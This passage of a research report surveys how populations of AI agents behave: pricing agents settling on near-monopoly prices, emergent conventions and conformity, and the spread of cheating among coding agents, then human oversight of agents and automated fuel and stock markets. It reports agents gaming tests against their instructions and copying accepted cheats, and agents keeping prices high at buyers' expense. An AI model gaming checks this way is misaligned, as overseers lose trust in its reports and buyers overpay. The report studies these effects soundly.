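| **Firm 1 cuts to 1.60, firm 2 stays at 1.92** | 41 | 17 |

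A firm that cuts its price earns more for one round. If the other firm then cuts too, both may end up back near 22, so a firm that expects retaliation has a reason to keep its price high.

Fish and colleagues told each agent, in everyday language, to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation, and the agents never saw the demand formula. In each of 300 rounds, an agent saw past prices and its own results, wrote down plans for its next turn and set a price.

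Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions, running each 21 times. Both told the agent to explore many strategies. One also told it not to undermine profitability, and the other added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both produced prices above the competitive level, but the profitability wording led to much higher prices and profits nearly as high as a monopolist's. The reminder about undercutting gave the agents no new information, since agents with the profitability wording answered yes all 20 times when the researchers asked whether lower prices sell more.

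To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers reset the simulations to an early round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so a fear of price wars, or at least text expressing that fear, was part of the cause.

Better models haven't removed the problem. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profitability version with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79. That is about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and it gave the firms about 43% of the extra profit a monopolist could make.

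A merchant would have trouble anticipating any of this. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant into collusion, it said no. All the merchants in a town could therefore act in good faith while their customers overpay. The merchants profit from the high prices, so the agents are still doing what the merchants asked. The buyers would object, but they have no say in the sellers' instructions.

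People also keep prices high without agreeing to. Fish and colleagues cite research by Han, Huffman and Liu, who found that managers with stronger cognitive skills prefer to maintain high prices, while less able managers undercut their competitors. Pricing agents may let every corner shop set prices the way a capable manager does. Customers would still pay more, but the cause would be better pricing by each seller rather than a loss of control.

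### When competitors use different models

Real competitors will often buy their agents from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested markets of four sellers with the cheapest models from four providers, running each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. The collusion index is

(average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

so 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05.

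| The four sellers' models | Average collusion index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| **All Claude** | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| **All Gemini** | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| **All DeepSeek** | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| **All GPT** | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| **Two Gemini, two Claude** | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| **One of each** | 0.02 | 1.41 |

GPT's low score came from overpricing, not competition. Its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing, which was bad for everyone.

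The market with one of each model came close to competitive pricing on average, but 3 of its 20 runs ended with profits near the monopoly level and another 7 were partly collusive. Mixing models does not reliably protect buyers. The index averaged 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Which models are mixed matters more. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and came down to a fairly high price, which raised prices in several of the markets it joined.

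Sellers using Gemini gained less from the higher prices than their rivals did. In mixed markets, sellers using Claude or DeepSeek charged a few cents less and took more of the profit. A shopkeeper with a Gemini agent might see only mediocre profits and never suspect that the agent was helping to raise prices across the market.

Lee turned the models' reasoning off or down to the minimum to keep the comparison fair, so stronger models might behave differently. But the results show that a seller's agent with the same instructions can end up in a near-monopoly in one market and in a competitive market in another, so testing the agent before deployment would not tell its owner which to expect.

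Some changes do restore competition. Fish and colleagues also had two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. Agents reminded that lower bids mean higher profits often bid well below the item's value, and each made an average profit of 11.5% of that value per auction. Agents reminded that higher bids win more often bid almost the full value and made 0.6%. The second reminder, a single sentence, was enough to give the auctioneer a fair price, but bidders have no reason to include it because it reduces their profits.

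A ban may not work if agents are only instructed to follow it. *Institutional AI* (2026) studied pairs of AI-run firms that choose how much to produce. According to Lee's summary, telling the agents not to collude did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

### Preferences that no single agent has

Agents can also settle on shared habits that nobody would predict from testing one of them alone. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, later published in *Science Advances*), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each picked a letter from a list. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered their last five rounds but did not know they belonged to a larger group.

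Every group eventually agreed on a single letter. With ten letters to choose from, groups of every model but the oldest agreed within 15 rounds, with each agent playing about twice per round. Some letters won far more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference at the start.

A version with only the letters Q and M shows how this happens. Agents running on Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction and 48.7% in their second, both consistent with no preference. In their third they picked M 56.3% of the time. They had started to respond differently to histories that were mirror images of each other:

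| First interaction | Second interaction | Next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Played M, partner played Q | Played Q, partner played M | M, 84.8% of the time |
| Played Q, partner played M | Played M, partner played Q | Q, 45.1% of the time |

An agent with no preference between the letters would have the same percentage in both rows. The preference for M then reinforces itself, because agents nearly always repeat a letter that has just worked and M works slightly more often. Testing a new agent can't reveal the preference, since a new agent has no history to respond to.

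*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that interaction between agents can reverse a preference. Individual Llama agents choosing between the words "straight" and "gay" favoured "straight", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Results also became more predictable as groups grew. Above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

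Baronchelli writes that one could inspect every agent and still miss the group's preference, which is true if one looks only at each agent's own choices. But Flint and colleagues predicted the behavior of large groups by measuring how one model responds to every possible memory and then simulating the interactions. An agent's developer could therefore find such effects in advance, at least in simple games. To do the same, an ordinary principal would need this data about everyone else's agents.

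### Following a majority

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied groups that get stuck with an opinion their members would not otherwise choose. They tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In each step, one agent saw what all the others supported and declared its own view. The probability that it chose opinion A closely followed

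P(A) = ½ × {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1},

where m is the share supporting A minus the share supporting B, β is the strength of conformity and h is the agent's own bias towards A. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1 (invented values). When the group is evenly split, an agent chooses A about 60% of the time. When 90% of the group supports B, m is −0.8 and the same agent chooses A only about 6% of the time. A group that starts out mostly supporting B will stay that way, with over 96% backing B even though each member slightly prefers A.

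More than 60% of the opinion pairs could trap groups of Gemma 3 27B agents in this way, compared with 30% for ChatGPT. Other preferences were too strong to override. For example, Gemma agents always ended up favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels. Temporarily adding 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 permanently changed its majority view on one question about gender, but adding 225 did not do so on energy.

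De Marzo and colleagues use "misaligned" narrowly, to describe a group that ends up opposing the view it would reach from an even split, whether or not people would approve. The agents had nothing to gain or lose from their answers, whereas a shopping agent would have a budget, which gives it some reason not to overpay just because other agents do.

The naming game had similar tipping points. Ashery and colleagues found that between 2% and 67% of agents, depending on the model and the letter, had to stick to a new letter before everyone else switched. One person's agent is unlikely to shift a large market's habits, but a company that supplies 2% of all agents conceivably could.

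### How similar are the models' answers?

Competing agents might also produce the same outcome simply because they give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 language models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning and measured how close those numbers were. The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river. When DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote advertisements for iPhone cases, both used phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our".

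Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that Jiang and colleagues' study has no human baseline, which matters because any two answers to the same question will have something in common. In their own tests, 20–32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas scored above 0.8, the main threshold for calling answers alike. Jiang and colleagues' pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers by changing the prompt, so the problem is partly fixable.

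Neither study shows that agents would bargain alike, and Lee's four models priced very differently in the same market. The similarity the two studies found matters more for what agents write. If agents write nearly the same description for the bicycle seller and all her competitors, it no longer helps any of them stand out.

### Cheating that spreads

The largest of these studies, Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), examined rule-breaking in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six current and older commercial models. The agents wrote programs to pass a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. They could pass that test only by cheating in a way their instructions forbade, such as making the program return the wrong answer. An honest agent could fail the test or report it.

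With the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of their work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even without a teammate's example, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when Vaid told them that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents take an accepted cheat as a kind of permission, and that even a rejected one shows them how to cheat.

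Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each network with one planted cheater. Every agent could see the previous work of six neighbours, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This gap alone doesn't prove copying, because neighbours may behave alike for other reasons, but the same effect appeared in the team experiments, which changed only what agents saw.

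Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. But Vaid notes that another team found that an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so a model's record in one experiment may not carry over to another. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12%. All 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem.

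Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating has also spread without a planted example. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes 100 Gemini agents working on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a flaw in the grading program, and a way to exploit it spread through their shared library in 27 minutes. Fourteen percent of the agents cheated, while about a quarter audited the work, boycotted it or complained. According to Vaid, the agents that objected had no tools to stop the spread.

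A principal could see the cheat by reading her own agent's program, but reading a pricing agent's log would not reveal the problem, because she would find a series of sensible decisions to match competitors or leave the price alone. In both cases, testing the agent alone beforehand would be misleading. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated about one time in fourteen when tested alone, but almost every time in a team that had already accepted a cheat.

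### What the games leave out

None of these simulations includes a principal who can intervene. They show that people's initial instructions don't determine the collective outcome, but not that people would fail to notice and correct it. For example, a shop owner might lower her prices after customers complain, and a manager might remove a cheat from the shared record.

The simulated pricing markets have only two to four sellers, and new ones can't enter when prices are high. The customers follow a fixed formula and have no agents. Buyers' agents that compare every price could force sellers to compete harder, but they could also give sellers new weaknesses to exploit. *Institutional AI* cites a 2026 study by Affonso in which platforms and sellers each learn to exploit shopping agents' biases without any agreement between them.

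High prices in these markets also depend on the same sellers competing repeatedly, because otherwise nobody can punish a price cut. Shops that reprice the same goods every day do compete repeatedly. The bicycle seller has only one bicycle and may never compete with the same people again, so her agent can undercut them with little risk of retaliation. If agents did push up the price of used bicycles, the more likely reason would be that they all copied the same recent sales.

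## How people oversee agents in practice

People who delegate to agents can correct a bad outcome only if they notice it, so it matters a lot whether they keep following what their agents do. Most of the evidence comes from software developers, who were among the first to hand long tasks to agents and whose tools record what happens.

### Why automation can weaken its overseers

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises the work and knows what is going on. But the operator still has to take over when the system fails, often in a rare and difficult case. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same thing is happening with AI agents, where "oversight degrades the overseer".

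The small trader whose agent completes 200 deals a day could lose situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what it means. A trader who places every order personally knows that one supplier has been late twice this month. After a few months of reading the agent's summaries instead, the trader no longer knows such things and has no reason to question another order from that supplier.

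Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions even when they are wrong, makes this worse. If the agent recommends the late supplier and gives a fluent reason, the trader will probably agree. People are also more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view.

Making the trader approve every order does not fully solve the problem, because it leads to approval fatigue, Anthropic's term for people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. This fatigue probably helps explain why testers in the company's experiment caught fewer of the planted dangerous commands as requests piled up, though testers who got through 50 requests in a session may have been hastier to begin with.

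Over the years, the trader may also lose the skill of choosing suppliers, and new employees may never learn it because junior staff no longer do that work.

Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. A tired overseer approves whatever reads smoothly, so training on those approvals would reward confident summaries and simple-looking plans, which are even easier to approve without thought. Mitchell and colleagues don't show that this has happened.

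Their evidence is uneven. Research on how people monitor machines goes back decades, but their sources on coding agents include a blog post and an anonymous Reddit post. Their slogan also covers effects that last for very different lengths of time. Someone who is tired of approving requests may recover after a break, but a lost skill could take years to rebuild.

### Do people lose the skill?

The most direct evidence on skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors perform worse without AI after getting used to it. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced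 it and the rest in the three months after. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. According to the review, a change in the mix of patients or the time of year could also explain the drop.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

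| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven less experienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they had the AI was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). In the Polish study, the corresponding figure for adenomas was 0.69. The Norwegian results are therefore consistent with a small loss, but are evidence against one as large as the Polish estimate.

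Neither study tests what happens when people hand over a task completely. The doctors still did the whole examination and watched the screen themselves, so they kept practising. A trader who never chooses a supplier gets no such practice, so the Norwegian result offers little reassurance about traders like that.

### What developers check

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers. Twelve of them were at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers set limits before an agent started, drew up a plan with it and reviewed the result afterwards. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never chose to read its reasoning.

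This can be a sensible way to work. The developers split large jobs into small pieces they could test separately, which left less to watch. One of them read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system. Others let agents run freely on prototypes they would soon throw away.

Some of their shortcuts were riskier. Several developers assumed that an agent had done what its plan described, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Developers also found it hard to understand code they hadn't written. One who wanted to make a very small change, such as resizing a font, first had to spend a lot of time working out how the agent's program worked.

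Reviewing the finished code also misses some of what an agent does, since an agent may read a password or delete a file without leaving any sign of it in the program. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 203 developers how carefully they checked both the code and the agent's requests to take actions.

Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers it was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 61% is less alarming than it sounds because it includes developers who did this for only one of the seven types of action in the survey. The most common type was access to the internet or connected tools, which 36% of developers often approved without close review. But 21% did the same when an agent asked to read secrets,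 such as passwords, or other sensitive files.

Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave their agents more autonomy made up for it with other safeguards. These developers tended to look less closely at requests for approval, and they were no more likely to restrict the agent's access or use other protections. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy users may hear about more problems and also approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Some developers may have learned about the problems from their own mistakes.

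Developers who inspected diffs, which show what an agent has changed in the code, were less likely to approve without careful review four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands. Diffs may help by giving people something specific to check, but developers who read them may also be more careful in general. All these answers come from volunteers describing their own habits, and conscientious people may be more likely to admit lapses.

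### Checking by exception

Someone who approves an agent's actions without looking may have stopped overseeing it, or may have learned to step in only when something seems wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) favours the second explanation, based on records from Claude Code. In these records, a "turn" is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

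| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| **Sessions in which every action goes ahead automatically** | about 20% | over 40% |
| **Turns the user interrupts** | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users let the agent work and intervene when it needs redirecting. If they had stopped paying attention, they should interrupt less often, but they don't. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, which doesn't require approving every step.

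The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it looks. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by saying no, but users who have turned approvals off have to interrupt it, so some of the extra interruptions may just replace refusals. Experienced users may also give the agent more to do in each turn. If a new user's turn contained 5 actions and an experienced user's 12 (both figures are invented), interruptions would fall from 1 per 100 actions to 0.75, even though interruptions per turn rose. Users who were unhappy with the agent may also have quit before they became experienced.

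The reasons for interrupting were also fairly ordinary. In 32% of cases, users wanted to correct the agent or supply missing technical information, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users already had what they needed.

Data from outside Anthropic also show people correcting their agents. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, usually by asking for a correction once the agent had finished. They pushed back about as often when the agent wrote all the code, a practice known as vibe coding.

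But code from vibe coding had 0.47 new security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote code together and 0.12 when people wrote it alone. The projects and users may have differed between these groups. Even so, people can evidently correct agents often and still miss security vulnerabilities.

People seem more likely to correct an agent's understanding or plan than to block a particular action, which helps explain this. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action.

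A 97% approval rate is consistent with careful review, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests if only one in 200 were dangerous. The planted commands are better evidence of how carefully people review because they show what people miss, and the testers approved most of them. Many users have also reduced the number of requests they see. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

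People therefore still check whether an agent is doing what they want, but they check how it does it much less often. The bicycle seller would probably object if her agent listed the wrong bicycle or missed her Sunday deadline. She would be much less likely to find out that it had told a buyer about the deadline.

Checking by exception is a real form of oversight and probably catches many mistakes that people care about, but it is unknown whether it catches enough of the serious ones. Anthropic's usage records count interventions but not the errors users missed, and its test with planted commands involved people who were approving actions one at a time. A fairer test would be to plant errors in sessions where experienced users had turned approvals off.

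Human involvement also falls as tasks get harder. In Anthropic's data from other companies' agents, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. The company suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. Somewhat reassuringly, only 0.8% of actions in the same data appeared irreversible, though a single irreversible action can do a lot of damage.

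Since August 2026, Anthropic has been making an automated check the default in Claude Code, so many users no longer approve routine actions. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the system goes back to asking the user. This fallback is sensible, but it also creates the situation Bainbridge described. After hours without being asked anything, the user has to make decisions in a session that has already gone wrong several times.

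### When AI writes most of the code

AI companies are an early case of heavy delegation. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing covered by Infobae (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. Daily code contributions per engineer were over 45 times their 2024 level, so engineers can hardly read all of the code as closely as they once read their own.

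At Google DeepMind, AI also writes most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). This is compatible with Anthropic's figure, because a person can steer a change without writing any of it. But the percentage doesn't measure how much thought went into the steering, and depending on how the company counts, it could include both a one-line instruction and a day of careful design.

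Anthropic has also tracked how often its own staff intervene. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Interventions most likely fell because the agent needed less help, but the numbers would look much the same if engineers had become less alert to faults that the success measure doesn't capture.

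Overseeing agents should be easiest at companies like these. Engineers know the work and have colleagues who review it. They can run tests, read logs and usually restore an earlier version of the code, and their employers pay them for the time they spend checking. The bicycle seller can't run a test to find out whether £185 was a good price, and she can't undo the sale once the buyer has left. Even the Anthropic employees in Project Deal barely noticed when a weaker agent got them worse deals.

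Dhanorkar and colleagues chose to study heavy users at well-resourced organisations, and they expect other people to have more trouble overseeing agents. But oversight is easier for consumers in one respect, because they have far fewer transactions to check. Someone whose agent makes one $200 purchase a week has time to look at it closely, and she knows better than any engineer what she wants to buy.

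Knowledge of the task seems to matter more than technical training. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. A model also rated each user's expertise at the task, so an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert by knowing exactly which accounting rules a program had to follow.

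| | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent actions per prompt** | 5 | 12 (experts) |
| **Words of output per prompt** | 600 | 3,200 (experts) |
| **Sessions with verified success** | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| **Troubled sessions that still reached verified success** | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| **Troubled sessions that ended in failure with no code written** | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

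Experts let the agent do more and still got better results, which fits the idea that they check by exception and do it well. However, one sign of expertise in the ratings was that the user corrected Claude rather than the other way round. People who caught mistakes were therefore more likely to count as experts, so the table probably overstates how much expertise helps. It also measures only success within the session, not whether the code worked later.

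Most of the benefit came from reaching an intermediate level, which is encouraging for ordinary users. The bicycle seller may well know enough about bicycles to supervise her agent. But she is probably a novice about pensions, so if the same agent also chooses her pension, she is less likely to notice a mistake, even though it would matter much more.

### When users like being steered

The best large-scale evidence on ordinary users comes from chatbot conversations rather than agent use. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model removed those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger Claude model then rated, on a scale from none to severe, how far each remaining conversation could distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over actions that ought to reflect their values.

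Severe cases were rare. Severe potential to distort users' beliefs was the most common kind, and it appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some severe cases, Claude confirmed users' elaborate theories that other people were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages with instructions on when to send them, and the users seemed to send them almost unchanged.

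The last pattern is close to delegation, and some people regretted it. They came back to say that a message they had sent didn't sound like them, or that they should have trusted their own intuition. The researchers found signs that users had acted out of line with their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million, and signs that distorted beliefs had taken hold in 0.048%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

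The ratings are fairly rough. In a validation test, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the two could still disagree a good deal. Still, the differences between topics were large. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Evidence from programmers may therefore miss the areas of life where people are most likely to let an AI system decide for them.

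Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential. They may have rated these before they saw the consequences, and people who leave ratings aren't typical users. Some people may also want to defer. But a company that judged its agents by customer satisfaction would get no warning from these ratings, and training on them could make the problem worse.

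## Markets where machines already deal with machines

Unlike the simulated agent populations, real markets in which software deals with software have principals who can step in. Some of these markets have run for a decade or more, with real money at stake, owners who can switch their programs off, and regulators who can change the rules.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to the national competition authority almost immediately, and apps show drivers the prices. Software that automatically sets pump prices became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) uses the price reports to measure the software's effect on margins, roughly the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays. The study is the closest real test of partial against full adoption,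 because it compares small local markets where none, some or all of the stations automated their pricing.

No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from behaviour. They looked at how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly its prices responded to the cost of crude oil and to local weather. For each of the four measures, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of those weeks fell within a four-week period. About 20% of stations met this test, according to a summary by two of the researchers, also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023). Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

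Simply comparing stations that adopted the software with those that didn't could be misleading, because a station with an unusually able manager might both adopt it and earn more. The researchers therefore used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted the software. If a brand's head office helps pay for it, the brand's stations become more likely to adopt it for reasons unrelated to their own managers or neighbourhoods.

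| Who uses pricing software | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| **A station with no local competitor** | No clear change |
| **Some of the stations in a market of two or three** | No clear change |
| **All of the stations in a market of two or three** | Up almost 40% |

Margins rose by about 15% across all adopters. In the working paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre in two-station markets where both stations adopted, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

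Customers therefore lost nothing measurable while only one of two stations had the software. A regulator who studied only the early adopters would have found no harm. A short trial would also have missed the harm, because margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software.

The delay is consistent with software that learns slowly, as the simulated pricing programs did. After both stations automated their pricing, each became more likely to match the other's price cuts immediately, but no more likely to match its increases. The simulated programs punished price cuts in much the same way.

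The size of the effect on margins is uncertain. For markets where every station adopted, the estimated increase was 28% in a 2020 working paper by Assad, 38% in the 2021 version and almost 40% in the version the journal accepted. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), which announces a talk by Ershov, gives 30%. The share of stations classified as adopters fell from about 30% to about 20% after the researchers changed the list of measures, so the classification depends a good deal on that list. But all three versions of the paper found that margins stayed flat when only one of two stations adopted.

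Inferring adoption from behaviour could also make the comparison between partial and full adoption less reliable. A manager who sets prices by hand may start changing them more often because the station across the road does, and would then look like an adopter.

Using brands also has a weakness, since a head office that paid for software may have changed its general pricing policy at the same time. But such a change should have raised margins at stations without competitors too, and those margins didn't rise. The researchers also tried using local broadband quality instead of brands, since the software needs a good connection, and got similar but somewhat larger estimates.

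It is less clear why margins rose. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from a single developer, a2i Systems. Two neighbours with the same supplier might compete less because of how the supplier designed its program, even if no program learned to retaliate. Clark and Ershov acknowledge that they could not observe which software competing stations used, and they want competition authorities to carry out a census. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of the field, rated an early version of the study as only "weak positive" evidence. That rating seems fair for collusion, but the finding that margins rose where everyone automated is better supported.

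Drivers could follow every price change, but when an app showed two similar prices, they couldn't tell that both were too high. The public price reports even helped the software, which could use them to watch competing stations. Station owners could presumably still switch the software off, but they earned more with it, and its developers said most owners let it run without intervening. The competition authority had the data but no obvious offence to pursue, because most jurisdictions allow firms to keep prices high as long as they don't communicate about it.

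### Germany's noon rule

By early 2026, German fuel stations were changing their prices 22 times a day on average, according to *Aufsicht über die Kraftstoffpreise* (2026), a briefing from the Bundestag's research service. The Monopolkommission (2026), which advises the government on competition, warned that drivers were buying when prices were low less and less often, and that stations could coordinate without collusion that an authority could prove.

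Since 1 April 2026, German law has let fuel stations raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they can cut them at any time. The government introduced the rule because the war in Iran had pushed up fuel prices, and it applies to all stations, automated or not. Still, it is a rare example of a state trying to make a fast, heavily automated market easier for people to follow.

It worked in that respect. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that price cycles fell from about eight a day to one. Prices were lowest in the late morning, which a driver can remember without an app.

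But margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents per litre, with no clear change for diesel. If that estimate is right, the rule cost petrol buyers more per litre than the 3.2 cents associated with two automated stations. The estimate is shaky because the law applied to every station at once, leaving none for comparison. The study also covers only about two weeks on either side of the change, during an oil crisis and the Easter holidays, and the effect was already fading by the end. Margins may have risen because a fixed time for price increases makes competitors more predictable to each other as well as to drivers.

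Later reports are consistent with the rule having made prices clearer but not lower. Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* reports that the government's first review found six to seven price changes a day and prices that were steadier but probably not lower. ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) reports that by September the upper house of parliament was debating whether to abolish the rule.

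On 2 December, the cabinet backed a cap on fuel prices based on purchase costs plus a margin. If parliament approves, the cap will start in early January, according to Schwarzwälder Bote's *Regeln beim geplanten Spritpreisdeckel werden verschärft* (2026). So the state can still influence pump prices, but only with a crude measure that requires officials to decide what margin is reasonable.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

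A market can also go wrong too quickly for any parliament to respond. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The federal regulators for shares and futures, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the sequence of events in a joint report.

1. That afternoon, the main share indices were already down over 4% amid worries about European government debt.
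2. At 2.32 pm, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
3. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began selling them, largely to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with.
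4. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. At 2.45 pm, an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price of the futures began to recover.
5. Meanwhile, the fall had spread to individual shares. Many trading firms' systems paused automatically because prices were moving so strangely. With so few offers left, some orders went through at a penny a share and others at $100,000.

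Invented numbers can illustrate step 4. If 100,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program tries to sell 9,000 in the next. If traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until one minute's volume reaches 200,000, the program tries to sell 18,000, even though there are no new buyers.

During the 2010 flash crash, the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points before closing down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their values moments earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

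Most firms could still control their own programs, and many stopped them. This was sensible for each firm but left the market with even fewer buyers. Control over one's own agent can therefore make the collective outcome worse if everyone uses it at once.

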